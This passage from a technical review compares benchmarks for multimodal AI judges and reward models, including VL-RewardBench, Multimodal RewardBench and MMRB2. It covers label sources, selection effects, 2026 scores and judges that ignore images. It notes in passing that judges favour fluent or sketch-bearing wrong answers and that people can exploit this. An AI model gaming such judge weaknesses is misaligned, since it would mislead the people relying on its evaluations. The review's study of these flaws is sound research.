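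If errors were independent, a judge with 85% accuracy would get all six pairs for a prompt right only 38% of the time. In practice, the gap between accuracy and Acc+ is smaller because errors cluster on hard prompts and many prompts have fewer than six pairs. VL-MDR, the judge from *Learning What Matters*, reached 85.3% accuracy and 69.6% Acc+.

#### Counting both orders

A test can also present each pair in both orders. It can then count the two verdicts separately, or require both to be right:

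| Judge | Counted separately | Both must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Knows the answer to 60% of pairs, otherwise picks the first | 80% | 60% |

The two larger tests don't require a judge to choose correctly in both orders. Multimodal RewardBench shuffles each pair once and collects one verdict. VL-RewardBench collects five verdicts per pair, with a random order each time, and takes the majority. A judge that always picked the first answer would score about 50% on both tests, so a score near 50% could mean either guessing or extreme position bias.

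Taking the majority of several verdicts doesn't always make a judge more accurate. *VL-RewardBench* reports that GPT-4o's macro accuracy rose from 60.3% with one verdict to 62.7% with seven, but going from one verdict to five lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-72B by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B by 2.6. A likely reason is that voting amplifies a judge's existing tendency to be right or wrong. If a judge is right about a pair 60% of the time, the majority of five verdicts is right 68% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting hurts a judge on a test where it is usually wrong.

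### What do the labels record?

Papers often describe results on all four tests as agreement with human preferences, but the labels come from quite different sources:

| Test | Size | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 5,883 scores, 8,256 pairs, 1,470 rankings | Human opinions |
| MM-RLHF test | 170 pairs | Human rankings |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 pairs, 4,711 of them public | Human preferences for 654 pairs, right and wrong answers for nearly all the rest |
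| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 pairs, 1,247 in the public version | Labels from people, models and planted errors, all checked by people |

MLLM-as-a-Judge and the MM-RLHF test come closest to measuring human preference. For MLLM-as-a-Judge, six models responded to prompts drawn from 4,414 pairs of images and instructions, and six of the researchers judged the responses independently. They were a small group of specialists, so their opinions may not match those of ordinary users. The MM-RLHF test takes its labels from annotators' overall rankings of responses in the dataset of the same name. Those rankings reflect helpfulness and ethics as well as accuracy.

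Only one pair in eight in *Multimodal RewardBench* tests preference. For each pair of responses to a general question, three annotators decided whether each response was correct, then which was better. Pairs with exactly one correct response went into a correctness category. The preference category contains the pairs in which both responses were correct or both were incorrect.

Experts also checked the answers to academic and mathematical questions. The other 2,790 pairs, more than half the test, use labels from existing datasets. These pairs cover code, safety and short questions about images, such as how many objects a photograph shows. In the short questions, the worse response is a wrong option or number, so a judge can pick the better one by answering the question, without knowing which responses people prefer.

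The labels in *VL-RewardBench* have the most complicated history:

- **General questions, 183 pairs.** The labels began as GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback or users' votes on WildVision.
- **Hallucinations, 749 pairs.** Some come from RLHF-V, where people corrected the responses. Others come from RLAIF-V, where open models checked the responses, or from POVID, where the worse response contains planted errors.
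- **Reasoning, 318 pairs.** GPT-4o compared responses to questions with known answers and drafted the labels.

Five of the researchers then checked the labels. For the first two groups, they removed pairs that were mislabeled, had two wrong responses, or had two correct responses that differed only in style. For reasoning, they preferred the correct answer, or the more complete and logical explanation if both answers were correct. On a sample of 100 pairs, their average Cohen's kappa was 0.70, which is substantial agreement.

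This checking makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes most cases where preference depends on something other than accuracy. VL-RewardBench leaves out pairs whose answers contain the same facts, even though a user might strongly prefer the shorter, clearer one. Multimodal RewardBench also drops pairs if most annotators called them a tie or all three disagreed. A judge's score on either test is therefore weak evidence of how well it decides close cases.

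GPT-4o may have had an advantage on the reasoning pairs, since it drafted the labels and wrote some of the responses. It scored 70.5% on them, more than six points ahead of the next-best model. The researchers checked its labels against the known answers, which limits this advantage for pairs with one right answer. When both answers were right, GPT-4o's draft label could still have influenced the researchers' choice of the better explanation.

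### How the choice of pairs affects the score

VL-RewardBench is difficult because its researchers selected pairs that small models got wrong. Four models with about 7 billion parameters, including Qwen2-VL-7B and a version of LLaVA-OneVision, each judged a large pool of general and hallucination pairs three times. The researchers kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four models usually misjudged. They then checked these by hand and kept 932, removing about three-quarters because of a wrong label, an ambiguous comparison or a poor image.

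This selection explains why some models score far below the 50% that guessing would give. Qwen2-VL-7B got 19.1% of the hallucination pairs right, and LLaVA-OneVision 7B got 20.1%. The test contains the cases in which the models preferred invented details, so these scores don't mean that they usually do.

LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored 29.6% overall, about 20 points below random guessing. Judges built on this model may therefore improve partly by losing the particular errors that the test targets. A trained judge has to score well above 50% to show much skill.

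A judge's score on VL-RewardBench doesn't estimate how often the judge would be right in ordinary use. Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2% on the benchmark's selected pairs.

The selected pairs also cover a narrower range of errors than the category names suggest. Of the 895 that have a label for the type of error, 59% involve whether an object is in the image. Only 60 involve counting, the mistake in the toy train example, so a judge could be poor at counting and still do well.

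Multimodal RewardBench controls for style in its academic and mathematical questions. One model answers each question ten times, and the judge compares a correct and an incorrect response from that model, so it can't succeed by recognising a stronger model's style. The researchers dropped about 20% of the questions because all ten answers were right or all were wrong. Experts then rejected 40% of the remaining examples because the response reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, which is further evidence that a correct final answer is a poor guide to the reasoning behind it.

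The safety questions have a weaker design. In the 508 pairs about bias, a typical question shows a person and asks whether they are rich or poor. The better response is always "unclear", so a judge with a fixed preference for or against such answers can score near 100% or near zero. Length preferences had the same effect on the judges by Li and colleagues. As a result, their 2-billion-parameter judge beat their 8-billion-parameter one on the public test, 70.8% to 65.9%. Without the bias pairs and the short questions about images, the larger judge led 65.8% to 60.2%.

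The public version of the test omits 500 pairs about hateful memes because of their source dataset's licence. These pairs were among the hardest, and GPT-4o judged 58.8% of them correctly. Leaving them out slightly raises most judges' scores.

The MM-RLHF test avoids most of these selection effects because MM-RLHF sampled prompts at random from each of five categories in its dataset. But the test is small. The published percentages fit a total of 46 prompts, so one prompt changes Acc+ by 2.2 points. About 25 of the 170 pairs are about videos, so the image portion is even smaller. The sample also comes from the same collection as the MM-RLHF training data, which favours judges trained on that data.

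### Scores in 2026

Scores on all three newer tests have risen well above GPT-4o's original results. *Rationale Matters* (2026) describes Proxy-GRM, a judge that writes its own criteria before comparing two responses, and reports the highest Multimodal RewardBench score in the table. The VL-RewardBench score comes from DT2IT-MRM, the scalar model by Zhang and colleagues.

| Test | GPT-4o, original result | 2026 result | Judge |
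|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 65.8% | 83.5% | DT2IT-MRM |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 71.5% | 85.6% | Proxy-GRM |
| MM-RLHF test, accuracy | 74% | 89.4% | DT2IT-MRM |
| MM-RLHF test, Acc+ | 50% | 69.6% | VL-MDR |

No judge leads on every benchmark. DT2IT-MRM beat Proxy-GRM by about 8 points on VL-RewardBench, where Proxy-GRM scored 75.2%, but trailed it by about 6 points on Multimodal RewardBench, scoring 79.3%. BaseReward had already reached 91.8% on the MM-RLHF test in 2025.

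Zhang and colleagues also report 80.5% for DT2IT-MRM across all three tests. This figure counts every pair equally, so Multimodal RewardBench has 77% of the weight and the MM-RLHF test less than 3%. Averaging the three test scores instead would give 84.1%.

A judge's score can depend heavily on the test set-up. *MM-RLHF* reports 74% accuracy and 50% Acc+ for GPT-4o on the MM-RLHF test, but *Learning What Matters* reports 58.2% and 26.1% on the same test. The difference in accuracy amounts to 27 of the 170 pairs, and a different prompt or version of GPT-4o could explain it. A new judge's accuracy lead over GPT-4o may therefore be 16 points larger in one paper than in another.

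Small differences are hard to interpret even with an identical set-up. For a judge that is right about 80% of the time, the standard error on 170 pairs is about 3 points, before accounting for several pairs sharing a prompt. The larger tests are more precise, but they can't separate judges with very similar scores. Li and colleagues' largest judge scored 73.3% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 72.8% for GPT-4o, and they calculate that confirming this lead would take 13 times as many pairs.

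Judges with nearly equal scores on one benchmark can also differ in what they do well. Li and colleagues trained two versions of a judge on different kinds of altered captions. On five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the two scored 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the first scored 72.0% on hallucinations and 63.4% on reasoning, while the second scored 78.4% and 56.8%. A developer who wanted to catch invented objects would have good reason to choose the second version, but could hardly tell this from the Multimodal RewardBench scores.

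Progress is least clear on the pairs that test preference directly. GPT-4o picked the preferred response in 69.0% of Multimodal RewardBench's 654 preference pairs in its original evaluation. Chen and colleagues compared ten judges in *Learning What Matters* in April 2026, and none beat that figure. Their own judge and UnifiedReward-Think came closest, at 68.7%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.7% despite having the highest average across all categories. The comparison leaves out Proxy-GRM and the strongest general-purpose models of 2026, so it doesn't show the highest score a judge can reach. But among these ten judges, getting better at recognising correct answers hasn't brought a matching improvement in predicting which of two equally correct answers people prefer.

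## How closely do the best judges agree with people now?

On MMRB2, the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 76.3% of the time. GPT-5 reached 72.2%, and GPT-4o, which many benchmarks still use as their judge, reached 59.7%. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which Meta released in December 2025 and revised in January 2026. Some much smaller trained judges have since matched Gemini 3 Pro on parts of the test.

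### Pictures, edits, stories and reasoning

MMRB2 has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks, with responses from 23 models and agents:

- **Text-to-image:** two pictures made from the same written prompt.
- **Image editing:** two edits of the same image or images, which should follow an instruction and leave everything else alone.
- **Interleaved generation:** two responses that mix text and pictures, such as illustrated stories or how-to guides.
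- **Multimodal reasoning:** two worked solutions to a visual problem, some of which include sketches.

For the first three tasks, each label records which of two responses the majority of three annotators preferred. The annotators were paid $85 an hour and did not know which models had produced the responses.

Reasoning is the only task about answering questions, and its labels record correctness. The better response always has the right answer, and all three annotators found no major errors in its reasoning. The worse one has either a wrong answer or a right answer with reasoning that all three found seriously flawed.

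Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and each verdict counts separately, so guessing scores about 50%. None of the judges in this table had extra training for judging:

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
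| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% | 57.1% | 48.4% | 47.5% | 50.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 comes mostly from reasoning, where it is 9 points ahead, compared with 1 to 4 points on the other tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting point for R1-Reward, BaseReward and several other trained judges, does little better than guessing.

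### Is 90% the ceiling?

Hu and colleagues compare these scores with how often human annotators agreed with one another on the pairs kept in the test, which was more than 90% of the time. For the three generation tasks, the rate was 95.6%, excluding ties.

Annotators judged about 5,900 pairs for these tasks, and the researchers kept only 3,000. They removed pairs on which the annotators' ratings were far apart, pairs with an average rating near the middle of the scale, and pairs that the majority called a tie. If half the pairs were unclear, and people agreed on 95% of the clear pairs and 60% of the unclear ones, removing the unclear pairs would raise human agreement from about 78% to 95%.

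The human figure is therefore too high a target for a judge working on ordinary pairs. On WildVision's public votes, for instance, two experts agreed with users only 72.5% of the time. But the filtering also means that when a judge disagrees with the label, as Gemini 3 Pro does on a quarter of these pairs, it has usually missed a preference that was clear to people.

Another filter lowers the judges' scores by removing easy pairs. Before any human annotation, nine models judged each generation pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts. The researchers discarded the pair if at least 17 of the 18 verdicts matched (a 90% threshold). For example, if a third of all pairs were easy, a judge that was right on 98% of those and 70% of the rest would score 79% with the easy pairs included and 70% without them.

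VL-RewardBench also left out easy pairs, but did so by keeping the ones that small models got wrong. The MMRB2 filter removes pairs on which the models agree, whether right or wrong, so it doesn't push scores below 50% in the same way.

The nine models used to filter out easy pairs included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3-VL. The filter could slightly favour the models left out, because it removes pairs that the nine found easy, which aren't necessarily the pairs that other models would find easy. This can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's large lead on reasoning, because the researchers didn't use the filter there.

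### Harder pairs and added pictures

Judges do worse when both responses come from the same model, as 57.4% of the pairs in MMRB2 do:

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro, same model | Gemini 3 Pro, different models | GPT-5, same model | GPT-5, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | 70.4% | 79.7% | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Editing | 71.0% | 79.3% | 71.7% | 76.2% |
| Interleaved | 72.8% | 82.0% | 69.4% | 82.1% |
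| Reasoning | 78.7% | 79.8% | 68.4% | 70.8% |

Hu and colleagues explain that two outputs from one model differ only in details, whereas two models often differ in ability. When both outputs come from the same model, a judge also can't rely on recognising the stronger model's style. The same-model figures are more useful to a developer who plans to use best-of-N or reinforcement learning, because the judge will have to choose among outputs from a single policy model.

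Most judges also favour reasoning that includes images. The next table covers pairs in which one response contains an image, the other is text only, and the worse one has the wrong answer:

| Judge | Accuracy when the correct response has an image | Accuracy when the correct response is text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 40.0% |
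| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.0% | 33.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.0% | 40.3% |

When the correct response was text only and the wrong one included a sketch, GPT-5 failed to choose the correct one 60% of the time. When both were text only, it chose correctly 80% of the time. An added sketch can therefore lead GPT-5 to prefer a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B doesn't show this bias here, but only because it judges badly in both cases.

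Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same model doesn't help much. Hu and colleagues tested this with up to nine verdicts on 300 pairs per task. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Gemini models gained about 1 percentage point with nine times the computation, and the Qwen3-VL models gained nothing. The largest gain was Gemini 2.5 Pro's, from 71.3% to 72.5%.

### Have trained judges caught up?

In the original MMRB2 results, training improved small judges, but most of them still trailed larger models without that training. UnifiedReward and EditReward both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and EditReward learned from human preferences between edited images. They handle only some kinds of input, so the editing column covers single-image edits and the reasoning column covers text-only answers.

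| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 50.4% | 57.8% | 53.7% |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8% | – | 55.1% |
| EditReward | – | 67.2% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, untrained | 64.1% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 70.5% | 74.3% | 83.8% |

EditReward was about level with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B on editing, but UnifiedReward trailed that model on both of its tasks, and GPT-5 beat both trained judges. Hu and colleagues suggest that most trained judges fell behind because their training data was outdated. Several were trained on the output of older image generators, whose faults may differ from those of newer ones. This is plausible, but the untrained models that beat them are also newer and larger, which could alone explain the gap.

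In a later experiment, *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the untrained Qwen3.5-9B with new versions of UnifiedReward and UnifiedReward-Think built on it. On text-to-image pairs, the untrained model scored 66.3%, UnifiedReward-Think 65.5% and UnifiedReward 57.9%. Training had added 9 points to a weak model, but here it left UnifiedReward-Think 0.8 points below the untrained model and UnifiedReward 8.4 points below. UnifiedReward's drop would fit the idea that its training data has aged, if the new versions learned from much the same data as the old ones.

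Kan and colleagues used newer data to train two judges of their own, one for generated pictures and one for edits. For the first judge, they combined existing preference datasets with new pairs from ten recent image generators. They kept a new pair only if three experts all preferred the same picture and the ratings differed by more than 5 points on a ten-point scale.

Before comparing two images, the RubricRM judge writes weighted criteria for that prompt. It then scores both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and the image with the higher weighted total wins. The judge was first trained to imitate examples from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the human preference and had to write criteria and scores that led to it.

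The judge then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for matching the difference between Gemini's two scores on each criterion:

reward = (1 − |judge's difference − Gemini's difference| / 8) × direction

Direction is 1 if the judge favours the same image as Gemini, 0.6 if only one of them rates the images as tied, and 0.1 if they favour opposite images. For example, if Gemini puts Image A 2 points ahead on colour, a judge that puts A ahead by 1 point earns 0.875 for that criterion, and one that puts B ahead by 1 point earns 0.06. The total reward is the weighted average across all criteria.

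Most of the improvement came from imitation. On editing, it raised Qwen3.5-9B from 64.4% to 73.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 75.4%. The LLaVA-Critic-R1 results were the reverse, with imitation hardly helping, so neither method is reliably better.

In August 2026, Kan and colleagues also reported results for several frontier models released that year:

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing |
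|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| RubricRM 9B | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, untrained | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained | 74.4% | 74.9% |

RubricRM, with 9 billion parameters, does about as well as an untrained model more than 40 times its size. Each column covers 1,000 pairs, so differences of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance.

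The Gemini 3.1 Pro row may be copied rather than newly measured, because its figures are identical to the ones Meta's researchers reported for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.4 scores lower than GPT-5 did in Meta's test, which may reflect a different prompt rather than a worse judge. Gemini 3 Pro's scores from January 2026 are still the latest for a frontier model on interleaved generation and reasoning.

Other trained judges have also improved at judging edits. In February, *SpatialReward* (2026) reported 66.1% for a judge with 8 billion parameters. In October, *CheckDistill* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported 72.3% for a judge that scores one edit at a time without writing reasons.

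CheckDistill learns from a teacher, which is a version of itself that has more information. For each training example, Gemini 3.0 Flash writes a checklist of what the edit should change and preserve, then checks the result. In one case, the checks show that an edit failed to update a like count and delete a comment. The teacher receives these findings. The student receives only the instruction and the images, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each score. The trained judge gives four scores from 0 to 9 without a checklist, and a formula combines them into one number. It is 3 points less accurate than RubricRM, but it can score new edits without comparing them with old ones.

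MJ1, the judge trained to describe the images before comparing responses, averaged 77.0% over all four MMRB2 tasks, about level with Gemini 3 Pro. MJ1's base model has only 30 billion parameters, so trained judges can now match the strongest untrained models tested on MMRB2 at a fraction of their size. But not every kind of training helps, since the scalar judge that Li and colleagues trained without human labels did worse on MMRB2 than its base model.

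### Following a stated criterion

In MMRB2, judges pick the response that is better overall, but a user may care about one quality. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Omni-RewardBench, a test in which every pair of responses comes with a written criterion, so the better response can depend on the criterion. Three doctoral students labelled the 3,725 pairs, which cover nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects.

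(*Omni-Reward* appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. A different benchmark, also called Omni-RewardBench, appeared at ACL the same year, so scores under that name aren't always comparable.)

With ties included, GPT-4o averages 67.8% on the seven tasks that both it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can judge, ahead of Claude's 66.5%. Claude has the highest overall score only because GPT-4o's overall average, 64.6%, also includes two audio tasks that Claude can't judge. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

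The training experiment is more useful because it tests whether a scalar reward model can learn to follow a criterion in its prompt. Jin and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss to train two versions of MiniCPM-o-2.6, a small open model. They trained one only on general preferences, and the other also on 69,000 pairs with criteria that GPT-4o had written. Some of these criteria favoured the response that would normally lose.

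| Training | Answers about images | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 46.7% |
| General preferences only | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| General preferences and criteria | 60.2% | 65.4% |

For answers about images, training on general preferences alone didn't help, but the examples with criteria added 10 points. A judge that outputs only a number can therefore follow instructions if its training data includes preferences that change with the instructions.

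The comparison with the untrained model is slightly unfair. A scalar model's verdict counts as a tie when its two scores are close enough, and the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on the test itself. Without ties, the fully trained judge still leads on answers about images, by 72.8% to 66.1%.

Giving a judge detailed criteria doesn't always improve its verdicts, though. Pu and colleagues tested this in early 2025 by asking for a verdict with no criteria, with six fixed criteria, or with a checklist written for each question. The table shows three judges' agreement with people on answers about images:

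| Judge | Comparing, no criteria | Comparing, fixed criteria | Comparing, checklist | Scoring, no criteria | Scoring, fixed criteria | Scoring, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.0% | 75.7% | 78.7% | 47.3% | 47.2% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 68.0% | 67.3% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5% | 50.6% | 59.8% | 40.8% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

Checklists helped all three judges give the same score as people, but didn't help any of them compare answers. This is probably because a judge scoring a single answer has nothing to compare it with, so a checklist provides a standard. A judge that sees two answers can already measure each against the other, and a checklist can draw attention to points that didn't matter to people.

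Checklists can also mislead a judge. In one case, an item meant to check that a picture of a gun contained nothing harmful led Gemini 1.5 Pro to treat the gun itself as harmful and give the picture a low score.

The judges were much less reliable on generated pictures, video and audio. With checklists, their combined verdicts matched people's choices in 53.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% for text answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on this generated material fell from 52.6% without criteria to 30.3% with a checklist, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Pu and colleagues found that the model sometimes invented details that weren't in the responses. They also found that when a criterion didn't suit the task, such as coherence for a sound effect, judges often called a tie, while people chose the response that was better overall.

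## Do judges check the image, or only the text of the answer?

A judge can receive an image and still base its verdict mostly on the text of the answer. This causes an error specific to multimodal judging, in which a fluent, detailed answer wins even though the image contradicts it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a park bench and a question about the park's name. One answer correctly says the name isn't visible. The other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on the bench. The judge preferred the second answer, but when the researchers asked the same model directly for the park's name, it replied that the image didn't show one.

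Researchers test whether a judge uses the image by removing or replacing it and seeing if the verdict changes, or by changing a visual fact in an answer and seeing if the judge detects the change.

### Judging without the image

Zou and colleagues had six models compare pairs of answers with and without the image. The table shows how often five of them matched the labels:

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | MLLM-as-a-Judge, no image | VL-RewardBench, with image | VL-RewardBench, no image |
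|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |

Seeing the image never raised a judge's score by more than about 4 points, and LLaVA-1.6 did slightly better without it on one test. A judge can evidently get close to its usual score on these tests without the image, so a good score is weak evidence that it checks the image. The judges may still be using the images, because seeing them could correct some verdicts and spoil about as many others.

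Scoring has the same problem. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, wrote questions that can't be answered without the image and had 26 models score answers to them from 1 to 10. The models then scored the same answers again after one of nine changes to the input, such as a black image in place of the real one. The test has 1,804 examples drawn from 29 existing benchmarks. For changes that should lower the score, the measure is

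sensitivity = average of max(original score − new score, 0) / (original score − 1)

If an answer scores 9 with its own image and 7 with a black one, the sensitivity is 2/8, or 0.25. Sensitivity is 1 for a judge that always drops to the lowest score and 0 for one that never lowers its score.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
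| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Prometheus-Vision 13B | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Almost every judge detected answers that didn't fit the question, which requires only the text, but far fewer detected answers that didn't fit the image. Training models as judges hasn't solved this. LLaVA-Critic and Prometheus-Vision, which were trained that way, did worse than average on both image tests, and the larger LLaVA-Critic did worse than the smaller one. The weakness isn't inevitable, since Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored high on unrelated images.

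The black image is a slightly unfair test, because no score is clearly right when there is nothing to see. Lee and colleagues therefore let three of the judges answer "N/A". The judges did so for 7% to 26% of examples, and their results on the rest were slightly worse than before. The unrelated image is a fairer test because it shows something that contradicts the answer.

Asking the judge to inspect the question, image and answer in turn before scoring helped some models. It raised the average over all nine changes from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini, but barely changed it for LLaVA-Critic 7B. A shorter instruction to verify all three inputs lowered LLaVA-Critic's average from 0.65 to 0.60. Kumar and colleagues train their judge, MJ1, to follow a similar procedure, in which it describes the image before comparing answers.

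Reasoning before the verdict usually helped too. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's sensitivity to a black image from 0.54 to 0.68. Qwen3-VL 8B was an exception, with its reasoning version scoring lower (0.18) than its ordinary version (0.34).

A judge can therefore neglect the image whether it compares two answers or scores them one at a time. Zou and colleagues tested only comparing and Lee and colleagues only scoring, so their results don't show which format makes this more likely. Seeing two answers together can draw the judge's attention to a visual detail on which the answers disagree, but LLaVA-Critic caught hallucinations on VL-RewardBench more often when it scored the answers separately.

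### When the more informative answer is wrong

Zou and colleagues argue that judges neglect the image because they favour informative answers, which add explanations, facts or context to a minimal reply. To measure this, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. In 68% of the pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge, people had preferred the answer GPT-4o picked.

GPT-4o, used as a judge, agreed with people on 85.3% of the 68% of pairs where they preferred the more informative answer. On the other 32%, where people preferred the less informative answer, it agreed with them only 26.3% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, its overall accuracy would be about 56% instead of 66%.

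The gap between the two accuracies was 59 points for GPT-4o, 53 for Llama-3.2-Vision 90B and 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's gap may be too high, because the same model decided which answers were informative and then judged them. People can also prefer a shorter answer for reasons unrelated to accuracy, in which case the judge's mistake has nothing to do with the image. But removing the image widened the gap by up to 18.6 points, so the judges use the image to reject some attractive wrong answers.

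Informative answers tend to be longer, so a preference for length could produce the same result. When Zou and colleagues used only pairs of answers with similar lengths, GPT-4o's gap shrank from 59 points to 45. Length explains part of the bias but not most of it, so telling a judge to ignore length is unlikely to be enough.

Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct the answers before it compares them:

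1. The judge checks both answers against the image and rewrites unsupported claims. In one example it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the image doesn't confirm the exact model.
2. It merges the corrected answers into a single reference.
3. It compares the original answers with this reference.

This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench. Zou and colleagues had first corrected labelling errors in both tests, so these figures aren't comparable with those in other papers. On the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing.

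It is simpler to have the judge answer the question itself and use that answer as the reference, but this lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy to 65.1%. The judge started rejecting true details because its own answer hadn't mentioned them. BIRCH avoids this by starting from the candidates' own details, but it roughly doubles the time per judgement and depends on the judge's ability to spot the errors. With BIRCH, LLaVA-1.6 34B gained less than 3 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

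Pairwise judging is probably more prone to this bias than pointwise scoring, since Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive or elaborate style swayed text judges much more in pairwise comparisons. The preference for answers with added sketches on MMRB2 also appeared in pairwise comparisons. People can deliberately exploit judges' weaknesses to mislead them.

### Changing one visual fact

Removing the image is a crude test of whether a judge checks it, since a judge that uses the image may still miss a wrong colour or number. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, created answers that are wrong about the image but otherwise reasonable, then trained judges to rank them below correct ones.

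They started from an existing set of preference pairs with known answers. For each example, a strong model such as GPT-5 first checked that the preferred response was actually correct, then listed three to six visual details that the question didn't give away. A model then rewrote the correct response twice. Suppose the question asks how many wheels the toy train has if each car has four:

| Response | Example |
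|---|---|
| Correct | Four cars, so 16 wheels |
| Visual error | Six cars, so 24 wheels |
| Visual and reasoning errors | Six cars, so 20 wheels |

The second response is the important one, because its arithmetic is sound and only the picture shows that it is wrong. Park and colleagues discarded any rewritten response that still reached the right final answer, a useful check that Lin and colleagues' planted errors lacked. But this filter also lets the judge always find the wrong response by solving the problem, so it gets no practice with responses that reach the right answer but get an incidental detail wrong.

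The training set has about 3,000 examples. The judge scores all three responses together and is trained with GRPO to put them in the right order. The reward is the share of the three pairs that it orders correctly, so swapping two neighbouring responses gives 2/3. A judgement in the wrong format gets a reward of 0.

Park and colleagues tested the judges by pairing correct responses with versions whose only errors were visual. They also asked each judge the visual question directly, to separate judges that misread the image from those that read it correctly but still didn't prefer the correct response.

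| Judge | Misread the image | Read it correctly but judged wrongly | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge 7B, before this training | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge 7B, after this training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

For both untrained judges, more than half the errors came after the judge had read the image correctly, so better image perception alone would not have fixed those errors. Training nearly halved them and reduced total errors by about two-fifths. The untrained judges had also apparently been relying on flaws in the text, since they were more than 80% accurate when the wrong response contained both a visual error and a reasoning error, but over 10 points less accurate when it contained only a visual error.

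The improvement on ordinary responses was much smaller. Flex-Judge's agreement with people's choices on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 62.3% to 64.5% with ties excluded, and Qwen3-VL 4B gained about 3 points from the same training. With 10,000 training samples of each kind, Flex-Judge reached 64.1% using ordinary preference pairs, 64.4% using altered pairs, and 64.8% using altered responses with the three-way ranking reward. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the altered responses.

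Park and colleagues also report that training raised Flex-Judge's correlation with people's scores from 0.404 to 0.466, which would put it above GPT-4o at 0.439. However, the results they list for the 14 datasets average 0.303 before training and 0.350 after, while GPT-4o's average is 0.439, as reported. Training improved both scoring and comparing, but the claim that the judge matches GPT-4o at scoring is doubtful.

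### When a reference answer does the work of the image

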